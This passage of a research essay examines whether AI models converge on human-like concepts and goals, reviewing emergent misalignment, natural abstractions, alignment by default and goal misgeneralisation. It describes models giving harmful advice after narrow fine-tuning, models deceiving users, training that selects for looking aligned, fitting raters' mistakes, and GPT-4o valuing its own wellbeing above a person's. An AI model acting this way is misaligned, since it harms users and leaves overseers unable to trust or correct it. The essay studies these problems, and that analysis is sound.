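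The models also didn't converge on values that most people would endorse, so their growing agreement with each other isn't evidence of growing agreement with people. GPT-4o's choices, for example, implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, doubt that answers like these reveal stable preferences. They asked five models 180 survey questions about values and changed only the order of the answer options, or whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. The answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human survey data. A forced choice can also make a very slight leaning look like a firm preference, and Khan and colleagues report that the main findings of Mazeika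 and colleagues did not replicate when a model could say it was indifferent.

Models' estimates of what people want can also be inconsistent. If a traveller would pay $300 for one flight and $250 for another, they should be willing to pay $50 to switch from the second to the first. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for such estimates and found large, persistent inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce.

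### From stated preferences to actions

Even a consistent ranking might not influence what a model does elsewhere. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the forced-choice method with seven newer models and confirmed that their choices were consistent. The fitted rankings correctly predicted 94 percent of held-out choices. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and other texts for a competition, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. Each model wrote one version for an outcome it had ranked high and another for an outcome it had ranked low.

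Judges who didn't know which version was which preferred the text written for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which was indistinguishable from chance. The models had room to improve, since adding a plea for effort to the prompt produced text that won 76.8 percent of comparisons. Texts written for a harmful cause won only 40.5 percent of comparisons against texts with no cause attached. Consequences can therefore affect a model's work, but the rankings from the choice experiments didn't predict when they would.

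Writing quality is only one kind of behaviour, though, and a conscientious person might write equally well for either cause. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) let 20 models from ten companies choose between two tasks and then made them start the one they chose. The models agreed fairly closely about which kinds of question they preferred to answer. For example, they favoured explaining concepts and avoided ethical judgements and product recommendations. They agreed less about professional tasks, and some pairs of models had almost unrelated preferences.

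The researchers also gave the models free time. The models wrote 400 essays on topics they chose themselves. An AI model labelled 84 percent of the essays "contemplative", and many were about memory or attention. But when the models had web access and could run programs, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to make mathematical pictures, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

The closest agreement comes from *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a study of advice. The researchers took 3,000 real dilemmas from Reddit and wrote responses that each expressed one of ten values, such as security, achievement or benevolence. Five American and five Chinese models chose among these responses, and the researchers counted how often each model chose each value.

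| What the models chose | Agreement between models |
|---|---|
| Responses to dilemmas, by value (Huang and colleagues) | Correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Types of question to answer (Wang and colleagues) | Median rank correlation of about 0.79 |
| Professional tasks, by industry (Wang and colleagues) | Rank correlations mostly around 0.5 to 0.6 |
| What to do with free time and tools (Wang and colleagues) | Different activities |

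The tests differ in more than how much action they require, so the table shows only a rough pattern. The first result also looks stronger than it is. Each model's profile consists of ten numbers averaged over thousands of answers, so two models could disagree about many individual dilemmas and still have nearly identical profiles. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 wrote the responses and were also among the models tested. If the responses for some values were better advice, both models and people would choose them more often. This might help explain why the average human profile also correlated at 0.99 with the models'.

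Individual people's profiles varied far more, with correlations between −0.79 and 0.98. Some of that variation must be noise, because each person answered only about 107 questions. If someone has a 10 percent chance of choosing a certain value each time, their measured percentage has a standard error of about 3 points. But people also differ in what they value, so the values of a model that matches the average may still be quite different from a particular person's.

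Huang and colleagues also gave the models and the people a standard questionnaire about their values. Their answers correlated only weakly with the values they chose in the dilemmas, at 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people. Choosing a response to someone else's dilemma also differs from acting on a value. *STONIC* (2026), however, reports that in ten model configurations, the values a model endorsed predicted its later choices between conflicting values. Seven other configurations failed at least one of the study's criteria, and 18 lacked usable data.

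### Shared data and similar training

Mazeika and colleagues suspect that models' preferences converge because the models learn from overlapping text. Huang and colleagues attribute the convergence to post-training, the later training that makes a model behave as a helpful assistant. Both explanations are plausible, but neither implies that capable systems in general would reach the same preferences.

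Some direct evidence suggests that post-training contributes to convergence. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) cites studies of openly documented models that traced the similarity of their outputs to training on example answers, and a loss of diversity to training on comparisons between better and worse answers. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that later and larger models in the Qwen family form tighter clusters in a space of ten values, further from the human data. This doesn't necessarily contradict the high correlation between models and people that Huang and colleagues found, because the models in their study ranked the values much as people do but were more extreme. The Qwen clusters also come from projecting the ten values onto a simpler map, which can distort distances.

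Every model tested in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) avoided financial risk, but some companies' models avoided it more strongly than others', which suggests that particular training choices also matter.

Post-training may not explain all of the models' preferences. In the study by Wang and colleagues, more capable models were more averse to tedious tasks, such as putting words in alphabetical order, even though companies train models to do that kind of work. Developers also seem unlikely to have rewarded the models' preference for abstract reflection over practical questions. Human writing is full of complaints about boring work, so these preferences might come from the text used in pre-training. Wang and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no access to versions of the models from before post-training, and they didn't test people on the same tasks.

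Researchers could separate the explanations by comparing models with the same post-training but very different training data, or with the same data but different post-training. Until they do, agreement between models is weak evidence that intelligence by itself leads to shared preferences, because shared data and similar training would probably produce much of it anyway.

### Harmful behaviour from narrow training

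If training shapes a model's preferences, more training should be able to change them. Betley and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that a surprisingly small dataset can be enough. They fine-tuned (further trained) language models to write insecure code without warning the user, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. The apparent intention behind the code seems to matter more than the code itself, because this didn't happen when users in the training data had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class.

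Later researchers produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) found that separately fine-tuned models had similar activation directions associated with harmful behaviour, and used a direction from one model to suppress the behaviour in another.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, asked whether the models also share the components that produce the behaviour. They fine-tuned three copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on each kind of bad advice. For each copy, they found the direction that separated harmful answers from harmless ones. They measured how much each of 368 attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, pushed the activations along that direction. Three heads were among the top five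 in all three copies. If each top five had been chosen at random, about 0.001 heads would be expected to appear in all three.

The researchers then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model.

| Training data | Harmful answers | Top five heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
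| Risky financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between copies. Transplanting their output from one copy into another restored 59 to 119 percent of the effect that the second copy's own heads had on its preference for harmful answers. The replacement and transplantation tests used only nine prompts. The harmful and harmless answers that defined the directions all came from the medical copy, so the directions may partly reflect that copy's style or choice of subject.

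These results support the idea of shared value concepts within a model. Training on bad medical advice would probably not affect answers about other subjects unless the model represented different kinds of harm similarly. That representation may well have existed before the fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations for test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers to them would be afterwards.

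The evidence for convergence between models is weaker. The three copies began with identical weights, so they could have inherited the shared heads and directions from the original model. Their similarity doesn't show that networks trained from different starting points would develop the same concept of harm.

These experiments also show that a model can use the same concept to give harmful advice or to avoid it. When Haseeb and Tahir added more of the harmful direction to the medical copy's activations, the number of harmful answers rose from 12 to 17 out of 20. Soligo and colleagues reduced harmful behaviour by intervening on such directions.

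A more direct test would ask the fine-tuned models to sort advice into harmful and harmless. If they did this as accurately as before fine-tuning, the training would have changed how they use the concept of harm without damaging the concept itself.

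## The argument from shared representations to human-like goals

A model can represent harm accurately and still give harmful advice, so shared representations lead to shared goals only if some further assumptions hold. In full, the argument has five premises:

1. Capable networks converge on similar representations.
2. Human brains share these representations.
3. The shared part includes concepts of human values, as well as objects and language.
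4. Training builds a system's goals from concepts that the system already represents.
5. Among these concepts, training selects the one its designers intended.

If each of the five premises has an 80 percent chance of being true given the earlier ones, the chance that all five are true is about 33 percent (0.8⁵). Systems could still end up with human-like goals for some other reason.

The first two premises are partly true. According to Quanta Magazine, a 2021 paper on vision models described an "Anna Karenina scenario", in which successful models seemed to be alike while unsuccessful ones each differed in their own way. Later tests showed that image and text networks agree better on broad categories than on fine distinctions, and that recordings from IT cortex fail to predict many units in vision models. Hardly any of the tests involved the brain systems that people use to decide what they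 want.

The argument may not need a close match with the brain, though. A language model could learn what people value from what they write, whatever the geometry of its activations. Whether capable systems learn concepts of human values therefore matters more than how closely their representations match the brain's.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The main theoretical reason to expect shared concepts of value is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the alignment researcher John Wentworth has developed since about 2020. Under this hypothesis, many different learners find the same high-level summaries of the world because some summaries are much more useful than others. Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) gives the example of a tree. The exact positions of its molecules make no predictable difference to anything far away, because the random motion of the air masks their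 effects. A learner with limited memory does better by keeping the few facts that still matter at a distance, such as the tree's size and location.

Wentworth's telephone theorem makes part of this idea precise. In a chain of variables X₀, X₁, X₂ and so on, where each depends only on the one before, the information that Xₙ carries about X₀ can never increase with n. It also can't fall below zero, so it must level off. Wentworth interprets this to mean that, in the long run, information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost. For example, if each messenger in a chain gets a yes-or-no message wrong 5 percent of the time, the correlation between the original message and the nth report is 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.35 after ten messengers and 0.005 after fifty.

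Wentworth later described natural abstractions in terms of redundant information, which one can recover from many separate parts of a system. A gear's rotation speed, unlike the velocity of a single atom in it, is redundant because one can work it out from any small patch of the metal.

Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, reviewed this work and separated several claims that the hypothesis combines. One is that most learners draw on the same small stock of information about the world, and another is that this stock divides into roughly distinct concepts. For example, according to the hypothesis, few learners track a weighted mixture of a gear's speed and its temperature, although they could in principle. The hypothesis also implies that any general-purpose learner can learn a natural abstraction once it becomes relevant, and that people and trained networks both use such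 abstractions.

The review found no theorem that established any of these claims. It also found problems with the definitions, including that whether information is redundant can depend on the variables used to describe a system. For example, if two particles are always on the same side of a line, either both near +1 or both near −1, each particle's position reveals the side, so the side is redundant information. But a physicist could also describe the pair by its midpoint and the gap between the particles. The side can't be inferred from the gap, so in this description the redundancy disappears. The telephone theorem also covers only the limit of infinite distance, whereas a gear's speed matters only to people nearby.

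Chan, Lang and Jenner were also worried that Wentworth's project to test the hypothesis had produced no major experiments nearly two years after he announced it. Wentworth accepted several of their criticisms but not the one about the choice of variables. He argued that physical interactions are local and therefore favour some descriptions over others. The measured similarities between networks are limited, but they are still better evidence for the hypothesis than its mathematics.

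*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) argues more modestly that learners under similar pressures in similar environments tend to reach similar concepts. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both need to swim fast, but the shape also depends on having a spine, and squid, which lack one, look quite different. Concepts might likewise depend on a learner's design. As an example, the essay cites work by Fort and colleagues on image classifiers that process a picture at several resolutions. Tiny, meaningless changes to the pixels can make an ordinary classifier label an apple a toaster. The multi-resolution classifier labeled an elephant a dinosaur only when the picture was altered to show a green elephant with spikes. Both classifiers learned from ordinary photographs, but the one constrained to use several resolutions learned more human-like concepts.

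### Are human values a natural summary?

Wentworth argues that human values can be a natural abstraction even though evolution produced them as a jumble of rules of thumb that happened to help our ancestors reproduce. Evolution produced trees just as haphazardly, he notes, and "tree" is still a useful summary. People have values in roughly the way that trees have branching patterns, so a good summary of people should include what they value. *Alignment By Default* gives a 70 percent chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction, including neural networks, would end up with a simple internal representation of human values.

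If this argument works, it shows only that good predictors of human behaviour will have concepts of human goals, not that they will share those goals. Alien biologists would need a concept of human values to describe us, just as they would need a concept of digestion, but this would not give them a reason to adopt our values.

Wentworth has since become more cautious. The things people value, such as trees, food and other people, are probably natural abstractions, but Wentworth is less sure that "human values" is itself one. A system might represent food and people much as we do without having any compact representation of how much we care about each.

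Because values depend on biology and culture, only some systems would learn them. *An Ontology of Representations* argues that current models converge on the human-scale world as filtered through human instruments and theories. If so, models trained on human data are more likely to represent human values, since those values influenced what people chose to record. A system trained only on telescope images would lack this source of information about human values.

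There may also be several ways to summarize human values. A system could represent what people say they value, what they choose, or what they would want after thinking longer, and it could average over people with very different values. Matching any of these summaries exactly might still be a mistake. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss arguments that natural selection shaped some of our values in ways that undermine them. They add that, given humanity's moral record, aligning AI with human preferences could just as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one.

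In *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* (2026), David Dalrymple, known as davidad, proposes that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, language models grasped a natural abstraction of what it means to be good, which would be better than a description of human preferences. He argues that the most efficient way to become strategically capable is to learn almost all human concepts, including moral ones, and make them more coherent. Gabriel Alfour replies that neither people nor models have found such an abstraction, because human morality fails badly outside familiar situations and models give contradictory moral answers depending on the prompt.

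The evidence for davidad's view is hard for anyone else to check because it comes largely from long conversations with models, and davidad thinks question-and-answer benchmarks can't capture the property. Davidad also accepts that models in 2026 often try to deceive their users, and compares them to a calculus student who understands differentiation but makes mistakes in an exam. The analogy explains why a model with the right concept might apply it badly. But a student who understands the question can also write a wrong answer on purpose, and it is hard to tell from the answer alone whether the mistake was deliberate.

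### Alignment by default

Wentworth also offers a mechanism by which a concept of human values could become a goal, called alignment by default. It begins with a puzzle about what it takes to have the concept. A perfect simulation of every molecule in a person would predict everything that person did, so it would contain their values in some sense. But nobody could point to the part of the simulation that represents them. Real networks can't simulate every molecule, so they have to use summaries, and a summary may correspond to a simple direction in activation space. The mechanism then has three steps:

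1. A network trained for prediction develops a simple representation of human values.
2. Designers train it further on data about what people want, such as ratings of its answers. The ratings are only a proxy for what people value, because raters make mistakes.
3. The network can already score well by using its representation of human values, so training makes that representation guide its choices.

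The danger is that the network could score better by modelling the raters, including their mistakes. Suppose its concept of human values predicts 95 percent of ratings correctly, and a detailed model of the raters would predict 99 percent. By the usual measure, correcting the remaining errors takes 0.29 bits of information per rating in the first case and 0.08 in the second. If the model of the raters takes 2,000 more bits to specify, the smaller corrections make up for those extra bits after about 9,700 ratings. A learner that favoured the shortest total description would use human values up to that point and the model of the raters afterwards.

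Real training only loosely resembles this calculation, but the calculation shows why Wentworth thinks the data must be good enough to suggest human values but too poor to reveal how the ratings were produced. Wentworth says there may be no level of quality that meets both conditions. Convergence might make the problem worse, because a model that has read a lot about people probably represents "what people will approve of" just as simply as "what is good for people". The 2,000 extra bits could then shrink to almost nothing.

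If a network has a simple representation of human values, Wentworth gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that this kind of training would align it. Multiplying by the 70 percent chance that the representation exists gives 7 to 14 percent, in line with the essay's overall short-term estimate of about 10 percent. The main failure Wentworth expects is deception, which needn't be intentional. Designers would keep the systems that seemed to work, and so might select for looking aligned. Wentworth, the best-known proponent of alignment by default, therefore thought in 2020 that it would probably fail, and that the step from concept to goal was the weakest part.

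### Motives from human characters

*The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah at Anthropic (2026), has since given a different reason to expect human-like motives. It proposes that language models learn from human writing to simulate many characters, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this account, training selects a character whose motives already fit together, rather than assembling a goal from separate concepts such as "harm" and "approval". If so, it makes sense to reason about the Assistant's psychology roughly as one would about a person's.

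Emergent misalignment fits this account well, since a character who slips security holes into someone's code would probably be malicious in other ways too. It also shows that human-like motives aren't necessarily kind. Human writing contains dishonest characters as well as loving ones, which is presumably why the researchers recommend adding examples of good AI characters to the training data.

The account is more convincing for today's assistants than for much more capable systems. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) points out that the training data contain no examples of a superintelligent AI. Training a model far beyond human ability would force it to extrapolate the character, and the result may differ from what people would want on reflection. People who greatly increased their own intelligence wouldn't have an example to follow either, but their extrapolation would start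 from human brains and the model's would not, so the results could differ.

The persona account also assumes that the character continues to explain the system's choices. Long training on tasks with automatically checked answers might add habits that no character in human writing has. The system's goals would then not come entirely from concepts or motives it had before that training.

### The pointers problem

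Even if a system has the right concepts and training draws on them, it is still unclear what it would mean to aim the system at human values. People's values concern things outside their heads, but people describe those things using their own model of the world, which is incomplete and partly wrong. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth asks which things in the world, or in another system's model of it, correspond to the things people care about.

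One of its examples is an AI system that shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks which they prefer.

| World | What the pictures show | Ranking based on the pictures | What the person wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No massacre | Ordinary life | High | High |
| Hidden massacre | Ordinary life | High | Low |
| Massacre in the news | Mass graves | Low | Low |

A system that fits the rankings perfectly would learn to keep massacres out of the news. Asking people to rank the system's actions instead of pictures wouldn't solve this, because they can't foresee all of an action's consequences. They might not understand some actions at all, just as someone in the Middle Ages wouldn't have understood genetic engineering.

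The deeper problem is that some of the things people value may not exist. Someone who cares about the happiness of ghosts wants the ghosts to be happy, not just to believe they are. A system that uses this person's picture of the world will make bad predictions, but a more accurate picture won't include the ghosts.

Behaviour also reveals only part of what people want. Most people would prefer strangers they will never meet to be happy, but nothing they do affects those strangers, so their choices don't reveal this preference. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2023), de Font-Reaulx argues that an AI system would have to predict the rest of our values from a limited sample, and that the structure of human values makes this possible. For example, if a parent wants their child to stay healthy and believes that a vaccine prevents measles, we can infer that they want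 the child vaccinated without seeing them choose it. A system with a good model of people could make many such inferences.

Shared representations would therefore help with part of the pointers problem. If "tree" is a natural abstraction, a person and a system can both pick out trees even though they represent them differently. But the system could have an accurate concept of a massacre and still learn from the rankings to avoid only massacres that are reported, because the data fit both that goal and the goal of avoiding all massacres.

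### Coins, keys and chests

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the intended one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained a network to play a game in which a character runs through obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the character still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, often ignoring the coin.

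Training couldn't have distinguished these goals, as Bayes' rule shows. If D is the training data, the relative probability of the two goals afterwards is

P(coin | D) / P(end | D) = [P(D | coin) / P(D | end)] × [P(coin) / P(end)].

If both goals lead to the same behaviour in every training level, the first factor on the right is 1, and the data don't change the odds. Suppose instead that the coin is somewhere else in 20 of 1,000 levels, and that a character heading for the end has a 50% chance of collecting it in each of those. Collecting it all 20 times is then 2²⁰, or about a million, times more likely under the coin goal. Neural network training isn't Bayesian updating, but Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in a few percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

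The coin game is an imperfect test of whether shared concepts lead to shared goals, because the network learned from scratch and may never have needed a concept of a coin separate from the end of the level. A second game in the study is more informative. The character had to open chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were more keys than chests, the character kept collecting keys it didn't need. The network must have distinguished keys from chests to play at all, so it had both concepts, but training had made it pursue keys as a goal in themselves.

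A large language model has an advantage over these networks because its training data includes text about people collecting keys to open things. Shared concepts could raise the prior odds of the intended goal, which is probably the most that convergence can contribute at this stage. How much they raise those odds depends on the alternative goals. "Open the chests" may be far more natural than "hoard keys", but "help the user" has close competitors that also come from human writing, such as "satisfy the user" and "do whatever graders reward". The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* describes a key open challenge as getting AI systems to behave as intended in situations unlike their training.

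### From alien concepts to alien goals

The opposite argument is that capable AI systems will have concepts unlike ours and therefore goals unlike ours, with disastrous results. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that advanced AI could cause human extinction, made a strong version of the first claim in a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism. He called AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and doubted that GPT-3's thoughts would translate well into human ones.

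Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) describes what would follow if that were right. If the system couldn't contain a faithful translation of human concepts, designers couldn't give it human values or get it to follow instructions reliably. Even a system with the goal of keeping humans around would have its own concept of a human, and might replace us with something that fit that concept but used fewer resources. Wentworth says that a 99 percent chance of doom would be reasonable in such a world, but gives only a 10 to 20 percent chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about AI concepts.

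Yudkowsky's reply to that essay was more moderate than the 2022 list. Yudkowsky expects AI systems to share some concepts about the natural world with humans, such as electrons, but to differ more on concepts tied to action. The differences would be largest for reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand" is one, since what is easy for a person may not be easy for a machine. Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective.

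This is a serious objection to expecting convergence on values. The experiments mostly compare pictures and descriptions of things, where Yudkowsky would expect the most agreement. But a system that predicts people also has to predict what they find easy, painful or appealing, even if it has no such reactions itself. A teacher who finds arithmetic effortless can still learn which sums a child finds hard. A system may therefore be able to learn reflective concepts from data about people, even if they are hard to acquire by introspection.

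Yudkowsky also objects that machine learning can't reliably aim a system at a goal its builders choose, even when the system has a suitable concept. Wentworth agrees that ordinary training won't do this reliably, and places more hope in other methods, such as finding the part of a system that searches for ways to reach a goal and connecting it to a different goal concept. The two disagree more about whether systems will have suitable concepts than about whether training would select them.

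The inference from alien concepts to alien goals is no stronger than the inference from shared concepts to shared goals. A chess program may evaluate positions in a way that no person could follow and still play to win, as its programmers intended. Measured differences in the geometry of two networks' representations don't show that either network lacks a concept, because differently shaped representations can carry the same information. And a system that couldn't represent any human concept would be less dangerous, at least at first, because it couldn't learn science from our books or manipulate us very well.

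A better version of the pessimistic argument requires only a small mismatch between human and AI concepts, and a very powerful search. An ordinary classifier agrees with people about nearly every photograph, but optimising a picture to get the highest possible "apple" score from it can produce something no person would call an apple. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* warns that an AI system's concept of goodness might fail in the same way.

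Whether it would do so depends on the kind of error. Suppose each option has a true value, measured in standard deviations from the average, and a system estimates it with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the system picks the option with the highest estimate, its true value averages 2.2 when there are 100 options and 4.3 when there are a million, so a more powerful search helps here despite the errors. Now suppose that one option in a million also hits a blind spot that adds 100 to its estimate. With 100 options, this almost never matters. With a million, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one such option exists, in which case the system will pick one even though its true value is usually unremarkable.

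Imperfect convergence is therefore dangerous if the differences include large, rare errors that a search can find. Classifiers clearly have such errors. It is less clear how often they would affect a system that can check its conclusions in several ways or ask people before doing something unusual. We can't tell from current similarity scores, because they average over ordinary inputs.

### What could survive a failed premise

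Several weaker conclusions don't need the whole argument.

| If this turns out to be false | This could still be true |
|---|---|
| Separately trained networks converge closely | A system trained on human text can learn the concepts people use |
| Human brains share the networks' representations | People and systems can refer to the same things despite representing them differently |
| Human values are a natural abstraction | Many of the things people value are, so designers can still refer to them |
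| Goals come from existing concepts | Human concepts still help to predict what the system does |
| Training selects the intended concept | The mistaken goal is one that people can recognise, such as collecting keys |

The most useful of these is probably that shared concepts make goals easier to specify. If a system already represents a million candidate concepts, a designer could in principle single out one with about 20 yes-or-no answers, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Describing the same concept from scratch could take far more. But the answers have to distinguish the intended concept from its closest competitors, and people have to get them right, which is hard in the hidden massacre case.

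Shared concepts could also make goals easier to detect. Chan, Lang and Jenner note that even if human values aren't natural abstractions, a network would be easier to interpret if it had simple representations of many other human concepts. They suggest putting more effort into making networks use human concepts if networks don't do so by default.

A system can represent a concept without having it as a goal, so researchers would also need to change the representation and see whether the system's choices change, and in which direction. Wentworth adds that we don't yet know what form a representation of human values would take, so researchers might not recognise one if they found it.

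A reliable test for alignment would matter even if alignment by default worked, because Wentworth's long-term plan in that case is to have the aligned system help design its successors. A system that only appeared aligned might pass on its flaws in a form that was harder to detect, and alignment by default provides no sure way to distinguish such a system from an aligned one.
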